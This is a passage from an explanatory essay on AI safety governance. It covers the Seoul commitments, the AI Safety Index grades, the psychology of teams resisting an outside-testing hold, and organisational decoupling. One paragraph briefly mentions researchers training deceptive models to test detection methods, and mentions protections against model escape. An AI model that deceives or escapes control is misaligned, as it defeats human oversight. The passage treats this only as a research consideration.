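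The text gives companies other kinds of leeway. Their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons. They can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, though they should still share these with trusted actors such as their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved.

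More disclosure would make the two conduct parts easier to check. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists items that signatories could share, including which internal teams and outside bodies will test a model, what resources they have and how long they will get. A regulator who received this information before training could later ask the testers whether they got that much time.

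### Who has checked

The Seoul text names no outside body to verify that companies keep their promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The Seoul text partly meets the first condition but meets neither of the others.

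Another promise was easier to check because its beneficiary could report whether the companies had kept it. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. The report covers only one moment and does not explain the delay, so the companies may have had a good reason for it. But it describes what the companies did, and it did not depend on what they chose to publish. The invented company's three-week hold can also be checked independently, since the testers know when they received the model.

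For the Seoul commitments, the non-profit SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks, which covers the document parts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on SaferAI's set of indicators and goes further, adding evidence from news reports and from a survey of the companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies, seven of which were among the first 16 to sign at Seoul:

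| Company | Overall grade (points) | Grade for safety frameworks | First Seoul signatory | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
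| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

By this account, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework, the most easily checked part of the Seoul commitments, more than a year after the deadline. Either company might argue that its models don't meet the commitments' definition of frontier AI, but all 16 companies promised to publish a framework. The index does not cover the other nine original signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung.

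### How the index arrives at its grades

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, and then averaged the six area grades. Since the standard is absolute, a company that kept every promise could still get a poor grade for promising too little. The index therefore measures something different from what Wang and colleagues measured. Meta scored 67% on the White House commitments and a D+ on the index.

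The headline that no company scored above a C+ also depends slightly on rounding. The institute appears to round scores down to the next grade boundary. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B−, since its 2.66 is closer to 2.7 than to 2.3. The institute also lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table but once calls it a C+ in the text.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition, but some of the fall could come from changes to the grading. Since then, the institute has added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and Robert Trager has joined the panel of graders.

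The institute chose the graders itself, for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and says they volunteered. Most are professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Some hold strong public positions: Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the institute's website. A panel chosen by an industry association might well have graded more kindly, though the graders' views do not make the grades wrong. Readers cannot see how far the seven disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published all 480 scores with their reasons.

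Some indicators measure endorsement or cooperation rather than safety practice. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Companies without a framework got some credit in that area for signing safety commitments, which one grader dismissed as "generic". Readers interested in conduct should look at the separate indicators before the overall grade.

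Five of the nine companies replied to the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The institute notes that xAI, which did not reply, had always answered before. The graders received the replies together with the other evidence, so the replies cannot contain the companies' views on their grades. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

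Its most serious charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders can check this by comparing dated versions of each framework, and can compare the new versions with the fourth Seoul promise, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Weakening a pledge does not by itself break the Seoul promises, though, because the text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

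The index separates disclosure from conduct more clearly on whistleblowing. It grades how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who raise concerns. Graders found that practice did not match policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Someone who read only the policy would have missed this, and the graders knew of it only because it had become public.

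A company can also be marked down for being candid. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to its own staff's use of new models, and it admitted that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The graders could criticise OpenAI for this because it had told them, but they could not tell whether the other companies did the same or worse. If graders mark down the admission without marking down silence at least as much, companies have a reason to disclose less next time.

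## Why people who share the aim resist the limit

Suppose the invented training team objects to the three-week hold without a good reason. Psychologists have proposed several causes for this kind of resistance, and each calls for a different response. A better schedule would help a team that didn't consider how the hold would affect its work, but the schedule may not be the problem for a team that resents taking orders.

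Almost all the evidence comes from outside AI. The experiments below tested students, members of the public and software developers in general, and the surveys covered scientists. None was designed to study people who train AI models, so each cause is only a possibility to check for in an AI team.

### Distant goals and immediate costs

Construal level theory offers a psychological explanation for why people can endorse "preventing severe harm" without considering that it might delay their work by three weeks. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that happen to others, or that seem unlikely. For example, a guest thinks of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before it she thinks about clothes and transport. On this account, the twelve team members thought about the purpose of safety when they signed their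 statement, and they think about the launch date now that the hold is close.

Hundreds of published experiments support the theory, but it did badly in a large independent test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions to think about something close or something distant. Participants then chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, one naming the purpose and the other naming a step. Locking a door, for example, could be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". The theory predicts that distance makes people prefer the purpose.

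| Type of distance | Effect in the original experiment | Effect in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Other people | No direct original | −0.27 |
| Unlikelihood | No direct original | 0.03 |

These effects are in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.92, a randomly chosen person who imagined the distant event would think more abstractly than one who imagined the close event about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, the figure is 52%, which is close to chance. The negative result for other people disappeared once the researchers controlled for how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

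Calderon and colleagues measured how people think, whereas Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, studied what people choose, which is closer to the team's situation. In four experiments, people were more likely to choose what they felt they should do when the choice would take effect later. One experiment tested policies that people felt they should support but did not want, including one on petrol prices. According to *Beware Commitment*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that reproduces the description of the experiment, half the participants read that the policy would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and half that it would start as soon as possible. Support was higher for the later start.

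This result could be right even if construal level theory is wrong, since people may care less about costs they will bear later. But all four experiments come from the same two researchers, so the result deserves only moderate confidence.

The sign of this cause in a team is that members accept the hold for next year's models, ask to exempt the current one, and make the same request a year later. A single request for a later start is weak evidence, because the team may need the time to prepare. The head of safety can check by asking the team to put the three-week hold into its launch calendar on the day it agrees to it. If support drops when the dates go in, the members had probably not considered the delay when they agreed.

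### Solution aversion

People sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. Campbell explained in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." In one experiment, participants read about a policy response to climate change and said whether they agreed with a statement of the science. Among Republicans, 55% agreed when the policy relied on the free market, but only 22% agreed when it relied on government regulation, even though the policy had no bearing on whether the science was correct.

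The crime study looked for the same tendency among people with more liberal views. Supporters of gun control rated violence by intruders as more serious when the proposed remedy fitted their views on guns than when it conflicted with them. Supporters of gun rights tended to respond to the two remedies in the opposite way, though less clearly.

Participants may have used the question about the problem to protest against the remedy, without changing what they believed. A Republican who dislikes regulation can express that dislike by disagreeing with any claim presented with it.

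*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested a related mechanism, whether self-interest leads people to deny a problem, and found no effect. Of the 4,000 US adults in the study, some could take $20 from a climate donation and keep it, and about 41% did. Others could only decide how to divide the $20 between two climate charities. Participants then guessed how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and they earned money for an accurate guess. If people deny a problem to excuse their own selfishness, the group that could keep the money should have guessed higher. Its average guess was 33.3, compared with 35.6 in the other group, and the margin of error allowed for an increase of less than one scientist in 100.

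People who could keep the money were also no more likely to choose a video that played down climate change. But $20 is a small temptation compared with a launch that a team has worked towards for a year, and no one in the experiment faced a remedy they opposed. The result still gives some reason to doubt that people readily adjust their beliefs to suit their interests, at least when accuracy is rewarded.

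An AI team shows solution aversion when its estimate of a danger changes with the proposed remedy. A company with 200 researchers could tell half of them that it plans a three-week hold and the other half that it plans to hire more in-house testers, then ask everyone to estimate the chance that the next model has a dangerous fault. If the first half gives clearly lower estimates, the remedy has influenced them. A team of twelve is too small for this test, but the head of safety can compare what a member says about the danger now with what that member wrote before anyone mentioned a hold. New evidence could also explain a change, so she should ask about that first.

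Explaining the danger again is unlikely to win over a team like this. In 76 US experiments on climate attitudes, with 76,033 participants, attempts at persuasion had a very small effect overall, and they changed support for policies less than they changed belief in the problem.

### Lost freedom and professional control

Reactance is the urge to regain a freedom that someone has taken away or threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. *Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (Mazis, Settle and Leslie, 1973) is a field study of a ban in Miami on detergents with phosphates, which pollute water. People in Miami rated the banned detergents more highly than people in Tampa, where shops still sold them. The two groups weren't randomly assigned and may have differed in other ways, but the ban seems to have made the detergents more attractive.

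Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people's response to a restriction depends on how final it seems. Their participants read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who believed the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a control group, while those who believed it might still fail viewed it less favourably. If the same is true of safety rules, opposition to the hold will be strongest while the company is still debating it, and a poll taken then will overstate the resistance that remains afterwards. However, these were small experiments, and the participants were not defending their own work.

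Reactance is a plausible explanation when resistance grows but the burden stays the same. Suppose a team has voluntarily sent its last four models to outside testers, waiting three weeks each time, and objects only when the company makes the practice compulsory. The wait doesn't explain the objection well, since the team had already been accepting it. The team may still have a practical concern, because it could skip the wait to release an urgent repair when testing was voluntary. If it still objects after getting an exception for urgent repairs, it probably minds the compulsion itself.

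Professional autonomy concerns the narrower question of who is competent to decide, so a professional may accept a strict limit from colleagues and reject a mild one from a manager. *Extending the Mertonian Norms* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2010) drew on focus groups and a national survey of scientists, and concluded that scientists' norms include "governance" as opposed to "administration", roughly the view that scientists should direct research themselves through self-regulation and peer review rather than leave it to administrators. This shows that scientists value self-government, but it doesn't show that they refuse safety rules because of it. Of the causes discussed here, autonomy has the least direct evidence.

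A team that cares mainly about autonomy will ask who wrote the rule and who the testers are before it asks what they will test. It may accept the same hold from researchers whose work it admires. This concern can be reasonable, since unqualified testers would waste the three weeks. But self-regulation implies limits, so a team that invokes it should be able to name colleagues it would allow to stop a release. If it can't name anyone, it is asking for freedom from any review.

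### Moral licensing

People who have done something good may then feel entitled to do something less good, which psychologists call moral licensing. An AI team might feel that publishing safety research or signing the statement had earned it some leniency.

The classic experiments are in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). Participants given the chance to reject openly sexist statements were later more willing to say a man would suit a particular job better. Having shown that they were not prejudiced, they apparently worried less about looking prejudiced.

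Later evidence has weakened the case. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. They had already failed three times to replicate another prominent licensing experiment. Journals tend to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. One correction left an effect of about 0.18, and the other left no effect.

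The wish to stay consistent with an earlier endorsement would also make people more likely to accept the limit. Anyone explaining the team's resistance should therefore consider licensing only after the other causes.

The sign would be an appeal to good work unrelated to the model in question, such as "nobody has published more safety research than we have." The head of safety can ask whether that research changes the chance that this model has a dangerous fault. It sometimes does, for example when the team's published method already catches the faults that the outside testers look for. In that case the team is making an argument about risk, and she should check it.

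### The belief that one's own work is safer

Many people expect bad things to happen mainly to others. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates'. On average, they rated themselves less likely to suffer the bad events and more likely to enjoy the good ones.

Researchers have found this pattern many times, but they disagree about whether it shows a bias. Harris and Hahn (2011) argued that the usual method can produce the pattern even when people judge their risks rationally. One reason is that most members of a group can have below-average risk. If nine teams have one serious fault each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and the nine teams are right to call themselves safer than average.

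Scientists show a similar difference between their view of themselves and their view of colleagues. *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) reports a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The survey covered norms described by the sociologist Robert Merton, such as sharing results openly and putting the search for knowledge ahead of personal gain. Each norm has an opposite, such as secrecy or self-interest. The scientists rated how far they agreed with the norms, how far they followed them, and how far other scientists did, according to *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, a BITSS teaching page on research transparency.

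The largest gap was between the norms scientists endorsed and how they thought their colleagues behaved. On average, they thought other scientists followed the opposite of these norms more than the norms themselves. Scientists who described their fields as competitive also reported more behaviour that violated the norms, though a survey cannot show that competition caused it.

These answers don't show who is mistaken. Scientists may overrate their own conduct, or they may judge their colleagues by a few scandals. Maura Lerner reported in the press that 33% of scientists in an anonymous survey by the same team admitted that, in the previous three years, they had broken rules meant to protect the honesty of research. The rules ranged from minor to serious, and falsification was uncommon.

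Neither survey asked about danger, so applying them to AI takes an extra step. If model builders see themselves as scientists do, a team could sincerely support outside testing for the whole industry because it expects the testers to find faults mostly in other people's models. A request for an exemption based on the team's own carefulness is a sign of this expectation. The company can then ask every team to estimate its own number of serious faults and the average for all teams. If every team places itself below the average, most could be right, but at least one must be wrong.

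### Showing people the standard

A written reminder might help people who share an aim but lose sight of it at work. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US. Of the groups in the experiments discussed here, software developers are the closest to AI developers, although the study did not select people for AI work and predates today's models.

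Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The others read that the backbone was the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, written by a professional body, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most based on questions programmers had posted online.

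The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an inspection. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) chose to write software that would evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). Yet 100 of the 105 professionals had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

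That last figure reflects a weak form of endorsement, because someone can think that being ethical is advantageous without caring much about ethics. The samples were also small, so in the Volkswagen case the code could have lowered the share of willing professionals by as much as 13 percentage points without the study detecting it. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. Several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect. Because the comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, the study measured what a code adds to a general statement of values, which may be very little.

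Familiarity with a real case was more clearly associated with what people chose. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software. Twelve of the other 44 had agreed. The students who mentioned the scandal may already have been more interested in ethics, so it may not explain their choices. McNamara and colleagues suggest trying such cases as a way to influence decisions. For the training team, that would mean discussing a fault that outside testers found in a comparable model.

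The experiment relied on what people said they would do, and nobody enforced the code. The three-week hold, by contrast, blocks actual releases, whether or not anyone remembers it. The study is therefore a reason to prefer a specific rule over another statement of principle, but it cannot show how a team will react to that rule.

### When the team is right to resist

Anyone who knows about these causes may wrongly dismiss an objection as the product of one of them. The people who build a model often know things about it that whoever wrote the rule does not, so their objection may be sound.

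**The rule applies too late.** Suppose the team's records list 40 serious faults over two years, and 30 of them endangered the company's own systems while staff were using unreleased models. A hold between the end of training and public release comes too late for those 30, so even perfect testers could prevent harm from only 10. The team would be right to say that the company should bring the testers in before staff get broad access. OpenAI's disclosure showed that outside testing can come after staff already have that access.

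A misplaced rule can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. If managers treat a model as "tested" because it passed the hold, they may cut the in-house checks that would have found the other 30 faults. In that case the team's resistance would protect the goal, and a head of safety who attributed it to reactance would miss the evidence that the rule was misplaced.

**The rule blocks safety research.** Some researchers train small models to deceive people in order to test their methods for detecting deception. A rule against training deceptive models would stop these researchers as well as the careless developers it was meant for. The hold could cause a similar problem if it barred all access to a new model until the testers had finished. The company's own safety researchers would then lose three weeks in which they might have found a fault.

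An exemption can solve this if it is worded narrowly. An exemption for "research" in general would let the training team relabel most of its work as research. A researcher with a real difficulty can usually say which model and how many people she needs, for how long, and with what protection against escape. The company can therefore ask for a short written plan for each exempt project and check afterwards whether the work matched it.

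**The rule moves the work to a less careful rival.** If customers will not wait three weeks, they may switch to a company that tests less. The hold could then make each of the company's own models safer and still increase the total harm. Whether it does depends on three risks and the share of customers who leave:

- *u* is the expected harm per customer from the company's model without the hold.
- *h* is the harm per customer with the hold.
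- *r* is the harm per customer from the rival's model.

If *r* is greater than *u*, and *u* is greater than *h*, the hold reduces total harm as long as the share of customers who leave is below

(u − h) / (r − h)

If *u* is 2, *h* is 1 and *r* is 4, in any unit, the limit is 1/3. Total harm per original customer falls from 2.0 to 1.6 if a fifth of the customers leave, but rises to 2.5 if half leave.

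By the same formula, the objection fails if the rival's model is no more dangerous than the company's own untested model, because the hold then reduces harm however many customers leave. To make the objection work, the team has to show both that the rival's model is more dangerous than its own untested model and that enough customers would switch to it.

The calculation ignores that harm may not grow in proportion to customers and that a rival that gains revenue can train larger models later. The team also estimates *r* itself, and every company has a reason to believe that its competitors are less careful. But the argument can be correct, and a team that makes it sincerely should welcome a rule that binds the rival too.

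### How to test an objection

The objection "this test will delay us and find nothing" contains two claims. The delay is certain, and the team is entitled to count it against the test. The second claim is a prediction, and two questions help to show whether the objector has a reason for it or is rationalising a decision already made to resist.

**What evidence would change your mind?** A useful answer names a result that could occur, such as "If they found one serious fault that we had missed in either of our last two models, I would accept the hold." The company can then run a trial by giving the testers five older model versions, each with a serious fault that the team discovered later and has kept confidential. If the testers find none of the faults, the objector was probably right about these testers, but if they find four, the objector looks wrong. Both sides should agree beforehand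 on how many would be enough, since otherwise each could claim that a result of two supports its view.

"They would have to prove that it will never waste our time" is a poor answer, because no test could meet that standard. It is also a bad sign if someone raises a new objection as soon as the trial resolves the old one, although the trial may have revealed a real problem.

The objector may say that the evidence already exists, because the last six outside tests found nothing. Six tests are too few to show much. Testers with a 39% chance of finding a serious fault in any given model would still find nothing in six models about 5% of the time. Testers with only about a 10% chance would find nothing in 30 models about as often. Even 30 empty results cannot show whether the models were sound or the testers were poor. A trial with known faults tests the testers directly.

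Someone who objects to a three-week safety test because they believe it finds nothing should also see no safety benefit in requiring it of a competitor. If they want the competitor to run the test anyway, that belief was probably not their main reason for objecting. They may think their own team's models are safer, or they may want the competitor to lose three weeks as well.

There can be an honest explanation. Perhaps the rival has no in-house testers, so an outside test would find more there. The objector should be able to support that factual claim with evidence other than the rival's reputation. Or the objector may think the test is useless but believe that if their own company has to do it, the rival should too. That position is consistent, but it is an objection to unfairness, and the company should answer it as one.

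Together, the answers suggest what to do next:

| | Would not bind a rival | Would bind a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Names evidence that would change their mind | Probably a real doubt about the test, so run the trial | Ask what makes the rival's models different, and run the trial |
| Names no such evidence | Probably opposed to outside tests in general, so ask who else could check the work | Probably a rationalisation, so ask what the delay would cost the team |

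This is a practical procedure, not a validated psychological test, and a clever objector can learn the right answers. It works better if the company writes the questions down before announcing which models the hold will cover. The company should also ask what the objector would do instead.

A rationalisation can still be true. An engineer who objects only because she wants to launch on time may be right that these testers will find nothing, since her motive doesn't affect their skill. So the company should run the trial even when it suspects her motive.

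The head of safety should also say what evidence would change her mind. If the testers missed all five known faults, would she drop the hold or choose other testers? If no result would change her mind either, the team has good reason to doubt that her rule is meant to catch faults.

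## What keeps an organisation's promise from reaching its teams

Even if the training team has no objections left and the company makes the three-week hold official policy, the team may still ship on day four. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and daily work "decoupling". They also use the term when people follow a policy faithfully but the policy does nothing to achieve its aim.

### Policies adopted for legitimacy

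Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations need approval as well as efficiency. Public opinion, professions and the law create expectations about what a proper hospital, university or business should have, such as a personnel department. An organisation that meets these expectations is accepted as legitimate, which brings it money and a better chance of survival whether or not the department does any good.

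An AI company might adopt the hold in this way after customers and lawmakers start asking about outside testing. Its executives may sincerely think that a responsible developer has such a policy, much as a large company has a personnel department.

A general policy may not suit the daily work it applies to. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a bus company that must serve its required routes even if few people ride. An organisation could reject an expensive policy, admit that it doesn't fit the work, or promise to reform later, but each of these damages its standing. It can protect its standing by keeping the policy without changing how the work is done.

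In their account, managers hand the work to professionals and do not watch it closely, goals stay vague, and nobody collects the data that would show results. They wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. At the AI company, the policy might promise "testing by outside experts" while nobody records when the experts received the model. The experts' report might go to a committee that has no decision to make.

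People also assume that everyone else is doing their job. Executives assume that the team kept the hold, and the team assumes that the safety staff would have complained if it hadn't. Asking for the testers' letters would suggest distrust, so nobody asks. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often avoid looking closely. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this confidence as fraud, because people who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things work.

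Their article illustrates its propositions mostly with schools, hospitals and public agencies, and does not test them. They expected the separation to be widest where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organisation produces. An AI developer is a mixed case, because customers can tell within days whether a model writes good code but can't tell whether it has a rare and dangerous fault. The developer's managers therefore probably control launches much more tightly than they control the safety policy.

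Later research outside AI found the pattern in large companies. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed US corporations for six years around 1990, when they were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers. Many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried them out, while others left them largely symbolic.

Decoupling, the gap between an organisation's policy and its practice, can arise without anyone intending it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. At an AI company whose policy requires outside testing,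 one team might count a trial with friendly customers and another might count a visit from an academic, without anyone having decided to evade the policy.

The people who asked for the policy may also want less than they say. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that policymakers often promote practices as rituals, without really expecting organisations to take them seriously. The White House commitments of 2023 came with no mechanism for monitoring them, which could mean either that officials didn't expect companies to take them seriously or that the government lacked the legal power to monitor companies.

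### Policies that people follow without reaching the aim

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, separated two kinds of gap. In policy-practice decoupling, people do not carry out the policy. In means-ends decoupling, they carry it out, but it does little for the aim. Two invented companies with the same three-week hold show the difference:

| | Company A | Company B |
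|---|---|---|
| Releases | 10 | 10 |
| Releases with the full three weeks of testing | 4 | 10 |
| Serious faults known a year later, whoever found them | 20 | 20 |
| Faults that the outside testers found before release | 6 | 2 |

Company A ignores its policy most of the time. Company B always follows its policy, but its testers look for offensive language, while the model's serious faults involve its ability to break into computer networks. An inspector who checked only the dates would give B full marks, even though A's testers caught three times as many faults. Stricter enforcement would help A but not B, which needs different tests.

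Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some and tried to use them to show that a model was fair. They had tested for fairness, but they could not determine from the results whether the model treated people fairly.

Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to be more common when results are hard to measure, when people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and when the organisation faces conflicting demands. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), who summarise this work in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, consider AI ethics a good candidate for it on all three counts. Severe harm from AI is, if anything, harder to measure than unfairness, because a good safety test may prevent an event that would have been rare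 anyway.

Pressure for transparency can replace a gap between policy and practice with a gap between practice and results. Outsiders who catch a company ignoring its own policy see a moral failure, so the company has a strong reason to follow the policy visibly but less reason to ask whether it works. A regulator who publishes how many days each company's testers had could move company A towards full compliance, but might also encourage it to hire testers who find little. Schneckenberg and Truong, who reviewed research on means-ends decoupling, note that an organisation can truthfully implement its research policy and still miss the policy's goals.

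### The people who apply the rule

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about police officers, teachers and welfare workers, who deal with the public under rules that others have written. They have too many cases and too little time, and supervisors cannot watch every encounter. They cope by developing routines, such as sorting people into rough categories or concentrating on the cases most likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy, even where they differ from the official text.

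The equivalent at an AI company is the reviewer who decides which models need the full hold. Suppose she works 40 hours a week, receives 20 requests in that time, and needs eight hours to examine one properly. She can examine five properly or spend two hours on each of the 20. She may decide to approve anything described as a minor update without examining it, and teams will soon learn to describe their models that way. The policy still requires a full examination of every model, but in practice a team can avoid one by calling its model a minor update.

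The officials Lipsky studied dealt with members of the public who usually could not go elsewhere, whereas the reviewer deals with colleagues, some of them more powerful than she is. She may therefore take shortcuts that favour influential teams rather than harmless models.

A company can test whether workload is the cause by adding a second reviewer. If examinations get longer and more models wait the full three weeks, the first reviewer was overloaded. If the company refuses to pay for a second reviewer, or hires one and ignores both reviewers' findings, Meyer and Rowan's explanation fits better.

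### What studies of AI companies have found

The review by Deng and colleagues gives the broadest evidence from AI companies, but most of its 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and few looked specifically at generative AI. Much of the work is about fairness and transparency. The review calls for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its findings about budgets and deadlines could well apply to tests for severe dangers, but they are not measurements of frontier teams.

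**Awareness has risen.** Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who did not think fairness or explainability had anything to do with their work. Later studies found that even people without a formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered. Vaast (2025) used the best design for showing such a change, interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a broad shift in their field towards treating AI ethics as important. The sample is small and the interviews measure perceptions rather than behaviour, but the change cannot come from interviewing different people.

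**Responsible AI work has become a professional role.** In the earlier studies, fairness testing often depended on one motivated person, and some developers discovered bias by accident. One organisation told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Since 2023, researchers have found dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts for responsible AI, as well as internal audits and steering committees. Some companies now consider good documentation when they judge their staff's performance.

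**Time, staffing, training and authority lag behind.** More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which even people assigned to the work lack the expertise or training for it. The shortages take several forms:

- *Time.* Responsible AI staff often have to work within schedules set by the teams whose products they examine. Practitioners in two recent studies said that this reduced their checks for bias to surface-level ones.
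- *Staffing.* Companies put engineers on core model development first, and leaders tend to use new positions for products. Some practitioners reported that colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose work with more resources.
- *Training.* People who use fairness tools often do not know how one measure differs from another, and technical staff struggle to explain their results to managers.
- *Authority.* Review boards that could question a project are still rare. Where they exist, they often lack clear power and have little connection to the development process.

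Start-ups find it harder than large companies do to put their promises into practice. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses knew they should test their models for bias but had little capacity to do so while the business was trying to survive.

These counts show how often researchers report a barrier, not how many companies have it. Each paper counts once, whether it covers 12 people or 1,000, and even if it mentions the barrier only briefly. Many interviewees worked on responsible AI, and most specialists in any company would probably say their own field needs more money. Comparing their answers with those of accountants or security staff in the same companies would show how much of the complaint is specific to responsible AI.

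Evidence from executives helps with that last problem, since they control the budgets. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 top executives in the US and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, the survey found that organisations struggled to apply the responsible AI guidelines of major technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Executives therefore also report trouble turning principles into practice, but they blame the guidelines more than the budget, perhaps because the guidelines are easier to criticise than their own decisions.

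Awareness of responsible AI can rise while the obstacles to practising it remain or grow. If a company trains everyone to care about responsible AI but leaves its launch dates unchanged, more people will endorse the goal, but the same number of models will get proper testing. The gap between endorsement and implementation then grows, even though testing has not got worse.

### Who bears the risk of raising a problem

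Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews in technology companies and related organisations, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Their interviewees generally found product teams friendly, and one said that everyone claimed to be happy to help. But most lacked the power to require anything, so they relied on persuasion. They looked for influential people on a team, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", and presented their advice as a way to make a better product.

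Three features of the companies hindered ethics work. Product managers held the power, and their main concern was the launch. Teams worked towards numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefits of an ethics measure were hard to express in those terms. One intern had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke the personal relationships that the work depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

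As a result, whoever spoke up bore the consequences of stopping a product. Colleagues earned promotion by meeting targets and deadlines, and raising a concern threatened both. One interviewee, whom the researchers call "Dave", had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to report it without any protection. Others said this pressure was worse for women and people of colour, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination themselves.

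A formal hold before launch can make it personally easier to insist on safety testing. If every model must wait three weeks, the head of safety can have one tested without accusing a particular team of carelessness. Someone will still need courage to delay the launch if the testers find a fault and the rule doesn't specify who can postpone it.

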